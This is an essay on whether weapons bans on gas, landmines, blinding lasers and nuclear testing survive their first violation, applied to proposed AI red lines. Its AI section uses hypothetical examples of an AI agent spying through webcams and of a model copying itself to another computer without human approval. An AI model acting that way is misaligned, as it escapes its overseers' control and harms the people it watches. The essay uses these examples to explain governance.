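# Whether Prohibitions Survive Their First Violation: Weapons Bans and AI Red Lines

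## Weapons prohibitions and AI red lines: the background

Since the nineteenth century, states have occasionally agreed to give up a particular weapon or a way of using one. Such agreements cover poison gas, anti-personnel landmines, blinding lasers and nuclear test explosions. In the last few years, governments, companies and researchers have proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI), called red lines.

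Sooner or later somebody breaks a rule like this for the first time. The parties who were keeping it then have to decide whether the rule is finished and, if not, what to do now.

Whether a prohibition survives its first violation depends partly on why it was obeyed. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and scholars disagree about why. Some attribute this to a tradition of non-use, in which each government holds back because it fears the precedent it would set and expects others to hold back too. CNDP's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, an essay on the website of an Indian disarmament coalition, notes that a single violation would, by definition, end such a tradition. Other scholars attribute non-use to a moral rejection of the weapon, which could survive a violation, much as laws against theft remain in force after a theft.

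### The basic terms

A *prohibition* is a shared rule against a weapon or a kind of conduct, whether or not a treaty states it. The rule against nuclear testing is the plainest example, because the treaty that bans all nuclear tests has never come into force. CTBTO (2026), the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, nonetheless describes a "firm and virtually unchallenged global norm" against testing. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the record supports it. Countries conducted more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996 and have tested on ten occasions since.

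A *taboo* is a prohibition so accepted that actors reject the forbidden act without weighing its costs and benefits. The usual example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Tannenwald argued that options some American decision-makers had once found plausible, such as battlefield strikes in a limited war, had become "practically unthinkable". Richard Price made a related argument about gas. According to E-International Relations' summary in *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, he argued that the ban became its own justification, and that it grew steadily less acceptable to reopen the old debate about how inhumane chemical weapons really were.

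Some prohibitions called taboos may not be genuine taboos. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment on American attitudes, found only a weak public aversion to nuclear use, and views depended largely on how militarily useful the strike would be. The public does not order nuclear strikes, so this does not refute Tannenwald's point about decision-makers, but it is a reason to say "prohibition" by default and "taboo" only when there is evidence for one.

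A *violation* is an act the prohibition forbids, done by an actor the prohibition covers. For example, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty commits a violation if it lays an anti-personnel mine. It is harder to determine which actors are covered than which acts are forbidden. Russia never joined that treaty, so it can lay the same mine without breaching it. But a prohibition can also cover states that haven't joined a treaty. North Korea has not signed the nuclear test-ban treaty, and the CTBTO still counts its tests as breaches of the norm.

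*Withdrawal* means leaving a treaty through the treaty's own legal procedure, which ends the state's obligations without violating them. Latvia gave notice on 27 June 2025 that it was leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), and its withdrawal took effect in December, after the required six months. Under the treaty, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

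After a suspected violation, *detection* means finding out whether a forbidden act took place, and *attribution* means establishing and publicly stating who committed it. Different bodies may do these jobs. In Syria, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding mission to investigate reported attacks, while a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations was responsible for identifying the attackers.

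*Condemnation* is a public statement by others that the act broke the rule. Ukraine's suspension drew one at a meeting in Geneva later in 2025. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the members of the Mine Ban Treaty concluded there that no state may suspend its obligations, and that these apply at all times, including during armed conflict.

### Four weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It forbids developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. Members must also destroy their stocks and any chemical weapons they abandoned on another member's territory. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a summary of the text, describes the verification rules, which are the most demanding of any treaty in force among the four. Each new member has 30 days to declare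 what it holds. Because many dangerous chemicals also have industrial uses, verification covers three lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Any member that doubts another can request a surprise "challenge inspection", which the other has no right to refuse.

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, dates from 1997 and entered into force on 1 March 1999 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times*, 2026). It bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which the victim sets off. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time for clearance. The treaty had 162 members in December 2026, not including the United States, China or Russia, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty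 at 29* (2026). It has no standing inspectorate. Members report on themselves every year, can ask one another for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and can vote to send a fact-finding mission. In practice, campaigners do much of the monitoring and publish an annual survey called *Landmine Monitor*.

States adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It is an annex to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Lasers for range-finding and targeting remain legal. Incidental blinding by these lasers is not a breach, but states must take precautions to avoid it.

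The protocol has no means of checking compliance, largely because the negotiators ran short of time. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the negotiations from inside the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would need verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. Austria proposed a mild article under which members would consult each other over problems of interpretation. India strongly supported it and hardly anyone opposed it, but the delegates ran out of time.

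The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Its first article, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and helping anyone else carry one out. The treaty does not define "explosion", but according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the term to mean a test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction.

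The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. Under CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but the treaty still lacked ratification from nine of the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

Most of the treaty's verification system is already running, although the treaty has not taken effect. Over 90 per cent of the CTBTO's 337 planned monitoring facilities are in operation. They pick up shockwaves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Within hours of a suspected explosion, a data centre in Vienna sends the signatory states its location, time, depth and magnitude. But these states cannot have an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.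 Inspections are designed to settle whether a doubtful event was a nuclear explosion, and they might also turn up evidence of who was responsible.

### What an AI red line is

An *AI red line* is an AI capability, behaviour or use that actors have declared must not occur. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines more strictly as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". The essay accompanied the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

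Some red lines limit what people use AI for. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans using AI for public social scoring, but it does not ban systems merely for being capable of it.

Other red lines limit what an AI system does, whatever its instructions. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* gives the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent must not spy on people through webcams, even when spying would help with a legitimate request.

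A red line can also limit what a model is able to do, even if no one asks for it and the model never does it. Both essays sort red lines only into uses and behaviours, but capabilities need their own category because AI companies' safety commitments rely heavily on capability limits. These commitments address abilities such as giving an amateur working help with a biological weapon.

The same worry can produce all three kinds of line, as with self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another computer. If a laboratory test shows that a model could do this, the model has crossed a capability line. If the model copies itself unprompted and without human approval, it has crossed a behaviour line. If a criminal directs it to spread copies of itself, the criminal has crossed a use line. Each case requires different evidence (a test result, a record of an incident, or proof of what a person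 did), and a different party has to answer for it. Nobody can therefore check the claim that "an AI has crossed a red line" without knowing which kind of line is meant.

Enforcement differs too. According to the World Economic Forum piece, authorities would police uses mainly after the fact, with penalties, and behaviours partly in advance, with design requirements. The essay on the OECD site goes further and would require developers to prove before release that a system will stay within the lines. Its answer to whether the makers of many current language models could do so is "probably they cannot". Read strictly, the proposal would keep those models off the market until somebody finds a way to build them differently, which is what its supporters want. A behavioural red line of this type would therefore require far more of AI companies at the outset than the laser protocol ever required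 of armies.

Red lines are also hard to word. The World Economic Forum piece says a red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but acknowledges that several of its own examples fall short. Whether an answer counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system that acquires more computing power to finish an assigned job might or might not qualify.

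### Why a threshold is not a ban

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying risk thresholds that advanced AI systems must not cross "without effective mitigation". Because of that condition, a developer whose model reaches the threshold can still keep the commitment by adding adequate safeguards, which would not be possible under a ban.

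Landmine law contains both types of rule. An amended protocol to the 1980 convention lets armies lay certain anti-personnel mines if they fence, mark and monitor the minefield. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to lay them even with these precautions.

A developer violates a threshold commitment if it continues without the promised safeguards after a model reaches the capability threshold. Reaching the threshold is not itself a violation, but the two are easy to confuse because people use "crossed" for both. Compliance also depends on whether the safeguards are "effective", and when the commitment is voluntary, the developer is usually the first to judge that.

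### Which violation counts as the first

Weapons bans seldom have a clean record before their supposed "first violation." Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, in breach of a 1925 protocol, so the attacks in Syria three decades later were far from the first. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, less than two years after the test-ban treaty opened for signature, though neither had signed it. The blinding-laser protocol is unusual because it was, according to Doswald-Beck, the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used on the battlefield.

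From here on, "first violation" means the first documented breach after states had widely accepted the rule. A secret breach counts only once someone documents it, because until then the other parties have nothing to respond to. Whether a rule was "widely accepted" is a matter of judgement. For example, one could date acceptance of the test ban to 1996 or to some time after the 1998 tests.

### The steps in answering a violation

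A party that has to respond can take the work in this order:

1. Decide what would count as *survival*: that most actors still obey the rule, still invoke it, and still treat it as binding on the violator. It is better to fix this early, before anyone has a stake in the answer.
2. Work out how this particular breach could bring the rule down, for instance by tempting others to copy it.
3. Establish that the forbidden act took place. Nuclear testing is the main case.
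4. Name the violator, condemn the act and decide on a punishment, as other states tried to do over chemical weapons in Syria.
5. Find out what the argument is about. In an *application dispute* the parties accept the rule and disagree over whether it covers this act, as with riot-control gas. In a *validity dispute* they disagree over whether the rule should bind anyone.
6. Keep the remaining parties in, which is now the problem with landmines.
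7. For an AI red line, check what exactly the actors agreed, whether it is a ban or a threshold, and where the comparison with weapons fails, before applying any of the steps above.

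## How to judge whether a prohibition has survived a violation

The definition of survival is hard to apply to a real prohibition because someone has to decide what evidence counts. Political scientists, who usually call such rules norms, have no agreed measure. In their review of the field, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), Lesch and Zimmermann found that assessments vary widely with the theory behind them and have often led to conflicting conclusions.

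The most usable scheme comes from two political scientists, Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann. In a 2019 article, *Norms under Challenge*, they called a norm robust when actors accept it in what they say and let it guide what they do. They proposed four indicators, which Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, list as concordance, third-party reactions to violations, compliance and implementation. The first three match the definition of survival. Concordance shows whether actors invoke the rule, third-party reactions show whether they still hold the violator to it, and compliance shows whether they obey it. Implementation gives some idea of how long the norm will survive.

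### The four indicators

*Concordance* is acceptance of the rule in treaties and public debate. The evidence includes signatures, votes, speeches and the violator's own statements. A government that denies the act, or pleads special circumstances, concedes that it is expected to follow the rule. But such statements can be insincere, and Simmons and Jo (2019) warn in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* that joining a treaty does not always signal deeper acceptance and that states vote for the same resolution for different reasons.

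Statements can become even less reliable after a violation. In *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force*, Petersohn examined the growing trade in combat services since 2013, which violates a norm against mercenaries. He argues that once somebody had broken the norm, every actor, including those who had obeyed it, had an interest in keeping up a "compliance façade". Nobody revised the norm, so counting official statements would not have revealed a problem.

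*Third-party reactions* are other actors' responses to the violation, such as condemnation, sanctions and prosecution. They are the most direct evidence that the rule still binds the violator, but also the most political, since governments punish enemies more readily than friends. In 2014, Russia and China vetoed a proposal to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court (ICC). It had 58 state sponsors, nearly 70 per cent of them European. Simmons and Jo treat the narrow sponsorship as a hint that the norm was weakening, but add that such votes depend on much besides enthusiasm for the norm.

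*Compliance* is the number of covered actors that obey. It is the easiest indicator to quantify and probably the most overused. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that norms can withstand even high levels of non-compliance. High compliance can be just as misleading. No army had used blinding lasers on the battlefield when states banned them in 1995, so years of obedience may show only that few commanders wanted them. Counts of breaches also omit any that nobody detected.

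*Implementation* means building the rule into laws and institutions. For a weapons ban, the evidence includes criminal statutes, inspectorates, budgets and destroyed stockpiles. This evidence is hard to fake, but it changes slowly. A statute can remain in force for years after officials stop caring about it, so implementation will often be the last indicator to show a collapse. It can also understate a rule's strength. Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, described a strong norm against mercenaries alongside notoriously flawed international law on them. The nuclear test ban is another strong norm with weak law behind it.

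The norms surrounding a prohibition are also worth checking. *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (2018) compared the norm of nuclear disarmament, which belongs to the larger non-proliferation regime, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which belongs to no regime. The comparison suggests that a group of connected norms can last even when one of them is challenged.

An earlier paper gives a simple way to combine the evidence. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, considered a norm stable as long as compliance is fairly high and the parties still describe breaches as breaches. Asking both questions gives four possible results:

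- Most actors obey, and they call the act a violation. The rule has survived.
- Most actors obey, but they no longer object to the act. The rule may have shrunk to make room for it, or may be about to go.
- Many actors break the rule, and the others still call this a violation. A rule can last some time in this state, though Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect constant non-compliance to destroy it eventually.
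- Many actors break the rule and few object. The rule is finished.

### Whose support counts

None of this establishes how many actors make up "most". Simmons and Jo accept an earlier scholar's conclusion that no particular number of states or amount of practice marks the point at which a norm is settled. They propose looking at how varied a norm's supporters are in region, kind of actor, and level of institution.

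Their main argument is an analogy with investing. A norm is safer when its supporters do not all face the same pressures, just as a portfolio is safer when its assets do not all fall at once. If every supporter of a ban on war crimes were a neighbouring state threatened by rebels, one wave of rebellion could make them all abandon it. A weapons ban has the same weakness if its members all border the same hostile power, no matter how many members there are.

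Simmons and Jo applied the approach to international criminal law, the rules that hold individuals responsible for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Besides treaties and UN votes, they examined opinion polls and the declarations of armed groups. Of roughly 300 rebel groups active between 1980 and 2015, about 60 had made some commitment to humanitarian law. In Kenya, where the government was campaigning against the International Criminal Court, 61 per cent of people agreed that prosecutions led by the court were important in fighting impunity. Simmons and Jo concluded that the core norms were robust, but that their application was still disputed and might be becoming more so.

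Sixty groups out of 300 is also a minority, and a rebel commander may sign a declaration mainly to look respectable. The method is better at exposing narrow support than at proving that broad support is sincere. It also needs to be adjusted for each rule, as its inventors say. The opinions of rebel groups matter very little for nuclear testing, which only states have carried out.

### Validity disputes and application disputes

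A violation usually starts an argument, and the subject of that argument is useful evidence of whether the prohibition has survived. The parties may dispute whether the rule applies to this act or whether the rule is valid. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, application disputes are normal, because nobody drafting a rule can foresee every case, and they often make the rule clearer. Validity disputes challenge the reason for obeying the rule at all, and over time they often weaken the rule.

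They illustrated this with two cases. Governments argued over when and how to apply the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. These were mostly disputes over application, which tend to strengthen a norm. The argument over the ban on commercial whaling also began with application, but it shifted to whether the ban was justified, which increasingly undermined the ban.

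They name two warning signs. The argument may shift from how the rule applies in a particular case to whether the rule itself is valid, or it may never end, so that nobody can say what the rule currently requires. They also expect fewer disputes over how a rule applies when it is precise, and when it forbids something instead of requiring action. Most weapons bans are precise prohibitions, so a long-running argument over what one of them covers is more worrying than the same argument over a vague duty to protect civilians.

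Disputes over how a norm applies can be difficult to tell apart from challenges to the norm itself, because governments have good reason to disguise one as the other. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) acknowledges that an application dispute can conceal a more fundamental challenge or gradually erode a norm. One practical check is whether the government claiming an exemption would grant the same exemption to a rival. If it would, and so would every other government, little of the rule may be left.

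Pressing a violator to explain itself also carries a risk. In the Duck of Minerva blog post *death to norms* (2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter distinguished breaking a norm and denying having done so from announcing that the norm does not or should not apply. She wondered whether activists who demanded that the Obama administration clarify its policy on killing terrorism suspects were defeating their own purpose, since the administration might respond by openly claiming the right to kill them. This was speculation, but it suggests that responders should consider which answer they are likely to get before they demand one.

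Even a dispute that ends quietly may leave the rule in doubt. In *The Politics of International Norms*, Stimmer separates agreement on the justification for an act from agreement on the act itself, which gives four possible endings. If states agree on both, they have clarified the norm. Her example is the American intervention in Afghanistan, after which states widely accepted that self-defence covers action against a state that willingly harbours terrorists who have attacked. If states agree only on the justification, they still recognise the norm but disagree about what to do. If they agree on neither, they are at an impasse. If they agree only on the act, the result is what she calls neglect, which is easy to mistake for success because states accept the same outcome, but they do so for different reasons and nobody has reaffirmed the norm.

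### What happened in six disputes

The fullest test of these ideas is a comparison of six norms in *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023). Four are contemporary: the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect, the moratorium on commercial whaling, and the duty to prosecute international crimes, which the ICC embodies. The other two are historical and concern privateering (licensed piracy in wartime) and the transatlantic slave trade, both of which states once accepted. *International Norm Disputes* uses extensive qualitative coding, in which researchers read the material and sort it into categories, to assess how the disputes affected each norm.

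Norms were likely to weaken when challengers disputed the validity of the norms' core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only how the norms applied, as long as those disputes did not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, disputes shifted from application to validity when actors saw the international institutions as procedurally unfair. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

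Lesch and colleagues later looked more closely at two of the cases. The United States challenged the prohibition of torture in the early 2000s, during its "war on terror". African governments challenged the duty to prosecute after the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's sitting president in 2009. The African challenge grew more radical and spread across the continent, while the US challenge did not spread, despite the country's greater power. Lesch and colleagues attribute this to how institutions handled disagreement. African members found the ICC and the UN Security Council unresponsive to their criticism, whereas the UN committee on torture kept channels for disagreement open. This suggests that a response to a violation should leave the other parties somewhere to complain, even when their complaints are unwelcome.

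The evidence comes from only six cases, none of them a weapons ban. The finding that validity disputes weaken norms is also partly circular if acceptance in public debate is one measure of a norm's strength, because a government that publicly rejects the norm has already lowered that measure. The finding is more informative where compliance or enforcement also declined.

### When a rule disappears altogether

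Panke and Petersohn put more weight on power than Deitelhoff and Zimmermann do. Panke and Petersohn (2012) argued that norms disappear when violations go unpunished and others follow. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn 2016) examines, through six illustrative cases, why some successful challenges abolish a norm and others only narrow it. In their account, a challenge can succeed only if the challengers are stronger than the defenders. Whether the norm then dies or narrows depends on how precise it is and how stable its circumstances are. A precise norm in changing circumstances dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable circumstances survives with a smaller scope.

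This is in tension with the earlier point about precision. A precise ban gives the parties less to argue about, but it also leaves them less room to adjust when a new technology or a war changes what they want. These claims could both be true, in which case a precise weapons ban might seem secure for decades and then fail quickly, which is a reason to watch the technology and the security situation as well as the parties' behaviour.

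Percy and Sandholtz reject the idea of norm death. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had declared dead or dying: those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring a formal declaration of war. In each case, they found that the norm had become obsolete or that states had modified or replaced it. This correction is useful, but they count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form. By that test, a ban could survive without protecting the people it was meant for. The definition of survival used here also requires that most actors still obey the ban.

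### A worked example: chemical weapons in 1988 and 1993

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and added nerve agents the next year. In 1991, the CIA estimated that chemical weapons had killed or injured more than 50,000 Iranians. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken. Estimates of the dead usually range from 3,200 to 5,000, most of them civilians.

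The outside world knew about the earlier attacks. UN specialists confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun in March 1984. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that month but did not name Iraqi forces until a statement in 1986. Its first resolution after Halabja, Resolution 612, came almost eight weeks later. In it, the Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war and told both sides to refrain, as if they were equally responsible. In August, the Council promised in Resolution 620 to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used them again. Iraq was gassing Kurdish villages near the Turkish border that same week, and the Council imposed no sanctions.

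Third-party reactions in late 1988 gave almost no sign that the ban had survived. The other indicators were less bleak. More than a hundred states belonged to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. When Iraq's foreign minister admitted in July 1988 that his country had used them, his excuse was that Iran had done so first. That was an application argument, because many members had joined the protocol on condition that they could retaliate in kind. Most states were not using gas, although American officials believed that as many as 20 had chemical weapons or were trying to get them. Implementation was poor. The protocol had no inspectors, did not forbid stockpiles, and arguably did not cover a government that gassed its own citizens.

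Recovery began soon afterwards. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the protocol. Some Arab governments at the meeting objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones, which was closer to a validity dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical weapons under international supervision. When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, 130 states signed in three days.

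| Indicator | Late 1988 | January 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Fairly high | High, though Iraq, Syria and Egypt did not sign |
| Third-party reactions | Very low | Mixed: Iraq had to disarm, but because it had invaded Kuwait |
| Compliance | Mixed: one large-scale violator, many suspected programmes | Fairly high on what was then known |
| Implementation | Low | Rising: a treaty with inspectors, not yet in force |

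In 1988, the Security Council's response alone would have suggested that the ban was dead, but less than five years later states replaced it with a stronger one. The new ban closed each of the gaps in the protocol by forbidding possession, ruling out retaliation in kind, and applying "under any circumstances", including inside a country's own borders.

The weak response may still have done harm. The Council had four years between the first confirmed attacks and Halabja to penalize Iraq. The recovery also owed a good deal to events that nobody planned as a response, chiefly the end of the Cold War and Iraq's defeat in Kuwait. Without them, the 1988 scores might have marked the start of a decline.

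### Common errors

People often generalise from one violator to all states. Ryder McKeown, for example, argued that the norm against torture was in crisis, partly because the American public seemed unconcerned about its government's conduct. Carpenter replied that the international reaction was the appropriate thing to measure, and that McKeown had no good evidence about it. The later finding that the American challenge to the norm did not spread supports her.

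Silence is harder to interpret. It sometimes means consent. Stimmer notes that a state has to protest publicly to avoid obligations under international law, and that under certain conditions silence is enough for a new interpretation to become a precedent. But a government may also keep quiet because the violator is an ally or a supplier, or because it hasn't yet decided what to say. Many of the governments that did little about Halabja signed the convention in 1993. The easiest way to find out what a government's silence means is to ask it for a statement, for instance by putting a resolution to a vote.

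A third mistake is to ignore what would have happened without the rule. Iraq's attacks do not show that the ban had no effect, because nobody knows how many other states would have used gas if it had been an ordinary weapon. Restraint may also have causes other than the ban. Iraq fired no chemical weapons at the American-led coalition in 1991, but Washington had threatened severe retaliation if it did.

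Finally, a verdict can be wrong because it comes too early. *How Norms Die* (Kutz 2014), an essay on how American policy abandoned its restraints on torture and assassination, concedes that reports of a norm's death are frequently exaggerated. Its example is the norm against torture, which President Obama arguably revived in 2009 when he prohibited cruel treatment of detainees in one of his first official acts. An early verdict can also be too favourable. When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, very few people knew that Iraq had used nerve agent against Shia rebels in March 1991, as investigators later concluded.

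The parties who have to respond cannot wait five years for a reliable answer. They can score the four indicators immediately, decide from the result which one most needs attention, and set dates to score them again, perhaps after one year and after five. In 1988, the first score would have shown that punishment and inspectors were both missing.

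## Why one violation can end a prohibition, and why it often does not

The four indicators describe a prohibition's condition after a breach, but not what might go wrong next. One breach can end a prohibition in three ways. Victims may retaliate in kind and never stop. Other actors may copy the violator, each making it easier for the next. Or actors may stop expecting others to comply. Which of these is under way matters because a response that stops one can speed up another.

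### Retaliation

Game theory offers a simple explanation of why states obey a rule that no higher authority enforces. Suppose several states could each gain by breaking a ban once, but all would be worse off without the ban. Each threatens to abandon it for good if any other state breaks it. A state that cheats gains *g* once, then loses *L* in every later period because the ban is gone. The state also cares less about the future than the present, so it gives the next period a weight of *d*, a number between 0 and 1, the period after that a weight of *d*², and so on.

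Its total future loss is *dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* and so on, which adds up to *dL*/(1 − *d*). The state therefore complies as long as

*g* ≤ *dL*/(1 − *d*).

If *L* is 1 and *d* is 0.9, the limit is 9, so a state benefits from cheating only when the gain is more than nine times the loss in a single period. If *d* is 0.5, the limit is 1. Only the state's concern for the future differs between the two cases. A government that expects to lose a war within months has a low *d*, so a ban that held for years of peace may fail quickly in a war that is going badly.

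*L* also depends on whether the victim can retaliate. If it can't, *L* is close to zero and so is the limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of past attempts to restrain weapons, gives several examples. Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had none. Germany bombed Poland in 1939 just after accepting President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians, and Poland managed only one air attack on Germany in reply. Bashar al-Assad's forces gassed Syrians who had no chemical weapons. In cases like these, outsiders have to impose the loss by other means, such as sanctions.

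Carrying out a threat to abandon the ban destroys the ban, which is especially dangerous when nobody can be sure what happened. Suppose each period has a one-in-ten chance of an accident or false report that looks like a violation. If every apparent violation sets off permanent retaliation, the ban will last ten periods on average even if nobody cheats. False alarms also make cheating more tempting, because a ban that will probably collapse anyway is worth less. In the example with *d* at 0.9, the limit falls from 9 to about 4.3, even if the other parties catch every real violation.

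If the victims retaliate for only five periods and then return to the ban, a false alarm no longer ends the ban, but the threat deters only gains of up to about 3.7 (with *d* at 0.9 and no false alarms). The victims can also wait for better evidence, although a real violator then goes unpunished for longer. Better detection makes this choice easier, which is a good reason to pay for it before anyone breaks the rule.

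### Imitation

A rule can also collapse without anyone retaliating. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the two of them are enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

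If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds that differ by only 0.01. Yet Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the original crowd as a mob and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

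More generally, the share of people rioting in the next period equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the share rioting now. The riot stops growing when the next period's share equals the current one. The outcome depends on the exact distribution of thresholds, not just their average.

If states behave at all like this, a ban's survival after one violation is weak evidence that the remaining parties are committed to it. The ban may have survived only because there was a gap near the bottom of the list. Similarly, a ban's collapse does not show that most parties wanted to end it.

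The example is encouraging for anyone responding to a violation, because changing one actor's mind can be enough to stop violations from spreading. The actor to persuade is the one most likely to violate next, not the violator's loudest critic. An actor's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining in exceed the costs, so a security guarantee or a credible penalty could raise it.

It also gives a reason to avoid retaliation in kind. In the second crowd, suppose somebody with a threshold of 50 breaks a window to punish the first rioter. There are now two rioters, which is enough for the two people with thresholds of 2 to join, and the riot spreads to everyone. Similarly, a state that answers gas with gas may deter the violator but still supply the second example that others were waiting for, whereas sanctions punish the violator without adding another violation.

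A gap between thresholds may only delay a cascade, however. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's model with people who sometimes depart from their thresholds. They simulated groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, only a quarter of the cascades reached nearly the whole group. With an average error rate of 3 per cent, practically all of them did within about 25 rounds, because a few people rioting by mistake were enough to bridge the gap. In groups of ten, the outcome remained hard to predict even after 100 rounds. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to predict with much confidence how many would follow if one of them resumed testing.

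Governments consider who has violated a prohibition as well as how many have, and they pay more attention to a rival than to a distant state. The United States, for example, resumed nuclear testing in 1961 after the Soviet Union did. Governments that seem to be imitating each other may instead be reacting to the same threat, which is a possible explanation for the recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty. The difference matters because persuading one government to stay in the treaty will slow imitation but do little about a shared fear of Russia.

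### Lost expectations

People may also obey a rule because they expect others to, even when they don't fear retaliation or depend on others' compliance. Laboratory experiments can isolate this motive. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) studied 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania. They gave each student and a charity the student chose $10 worth of tokens. Students decided 20 times whether to give some of their tokens to the charity, take some of the charity's, or do nothing. In a separate test, people recognised a norm against taking. No student's choice affected another student's money, and nobody could punish anyone.

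Donations stayed steady when participants could not see what others did, but were about 20 per cent lower when they could see the choices of the one or three others in their group. This was because participants gave much less after seeing others take, while seeing others give did not increase their donations.

In a third version, participants also learned whether the others in their group had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team. This trivial similarity stopped the decline. Participants now responded to good examples as well as bad ones, and their average donations were not significantly different from those of people who saw no examples. Bicchieri and colleagues think the shared trait made participants identify with their group. They acknowledge that they would need a further test, displaying random answers, to rule out an effect of the extra information itself.

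An earlier version of the work, *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, attributed the erosion of compliance to changed beliefs about the norm. The change had a major effect on people who had obeyed at first. This is worrying for weapons bans because the beliefs of their most reliable supporters have the most room to change.

There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to governments. Students deciding alone over a few dollars have no allies, lawyers or sanctions, and a fall of 20 per cent is well short of a collapse. But the asymmetry casts doubt on the common practice of responding to a violation by pointing out that nearly everyone else still complies. That message may work only if it comes from states the audience regards as peers, such as neighbours or allies.

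Violating one prohibition may also weaken others. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* uses the term "norm spillovers" for cases in which seeing someone break one norm makes people less willing to obey a different one. If governments react the same way, a gas attack could weaken the ban on landmines, and a responder who watched only the chemical weapons treaty would miss that effect.

One nuclear strike could also weaken the prohibition by making voters readier to approve another. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* offers indirect evidence on this. It found that Americans' views on nuclear use depended mostly on military usefulness, so an initial strike that appeared to win a war would probably raise approval more than one that achieved nothing.

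### When a violation strengthens the rule

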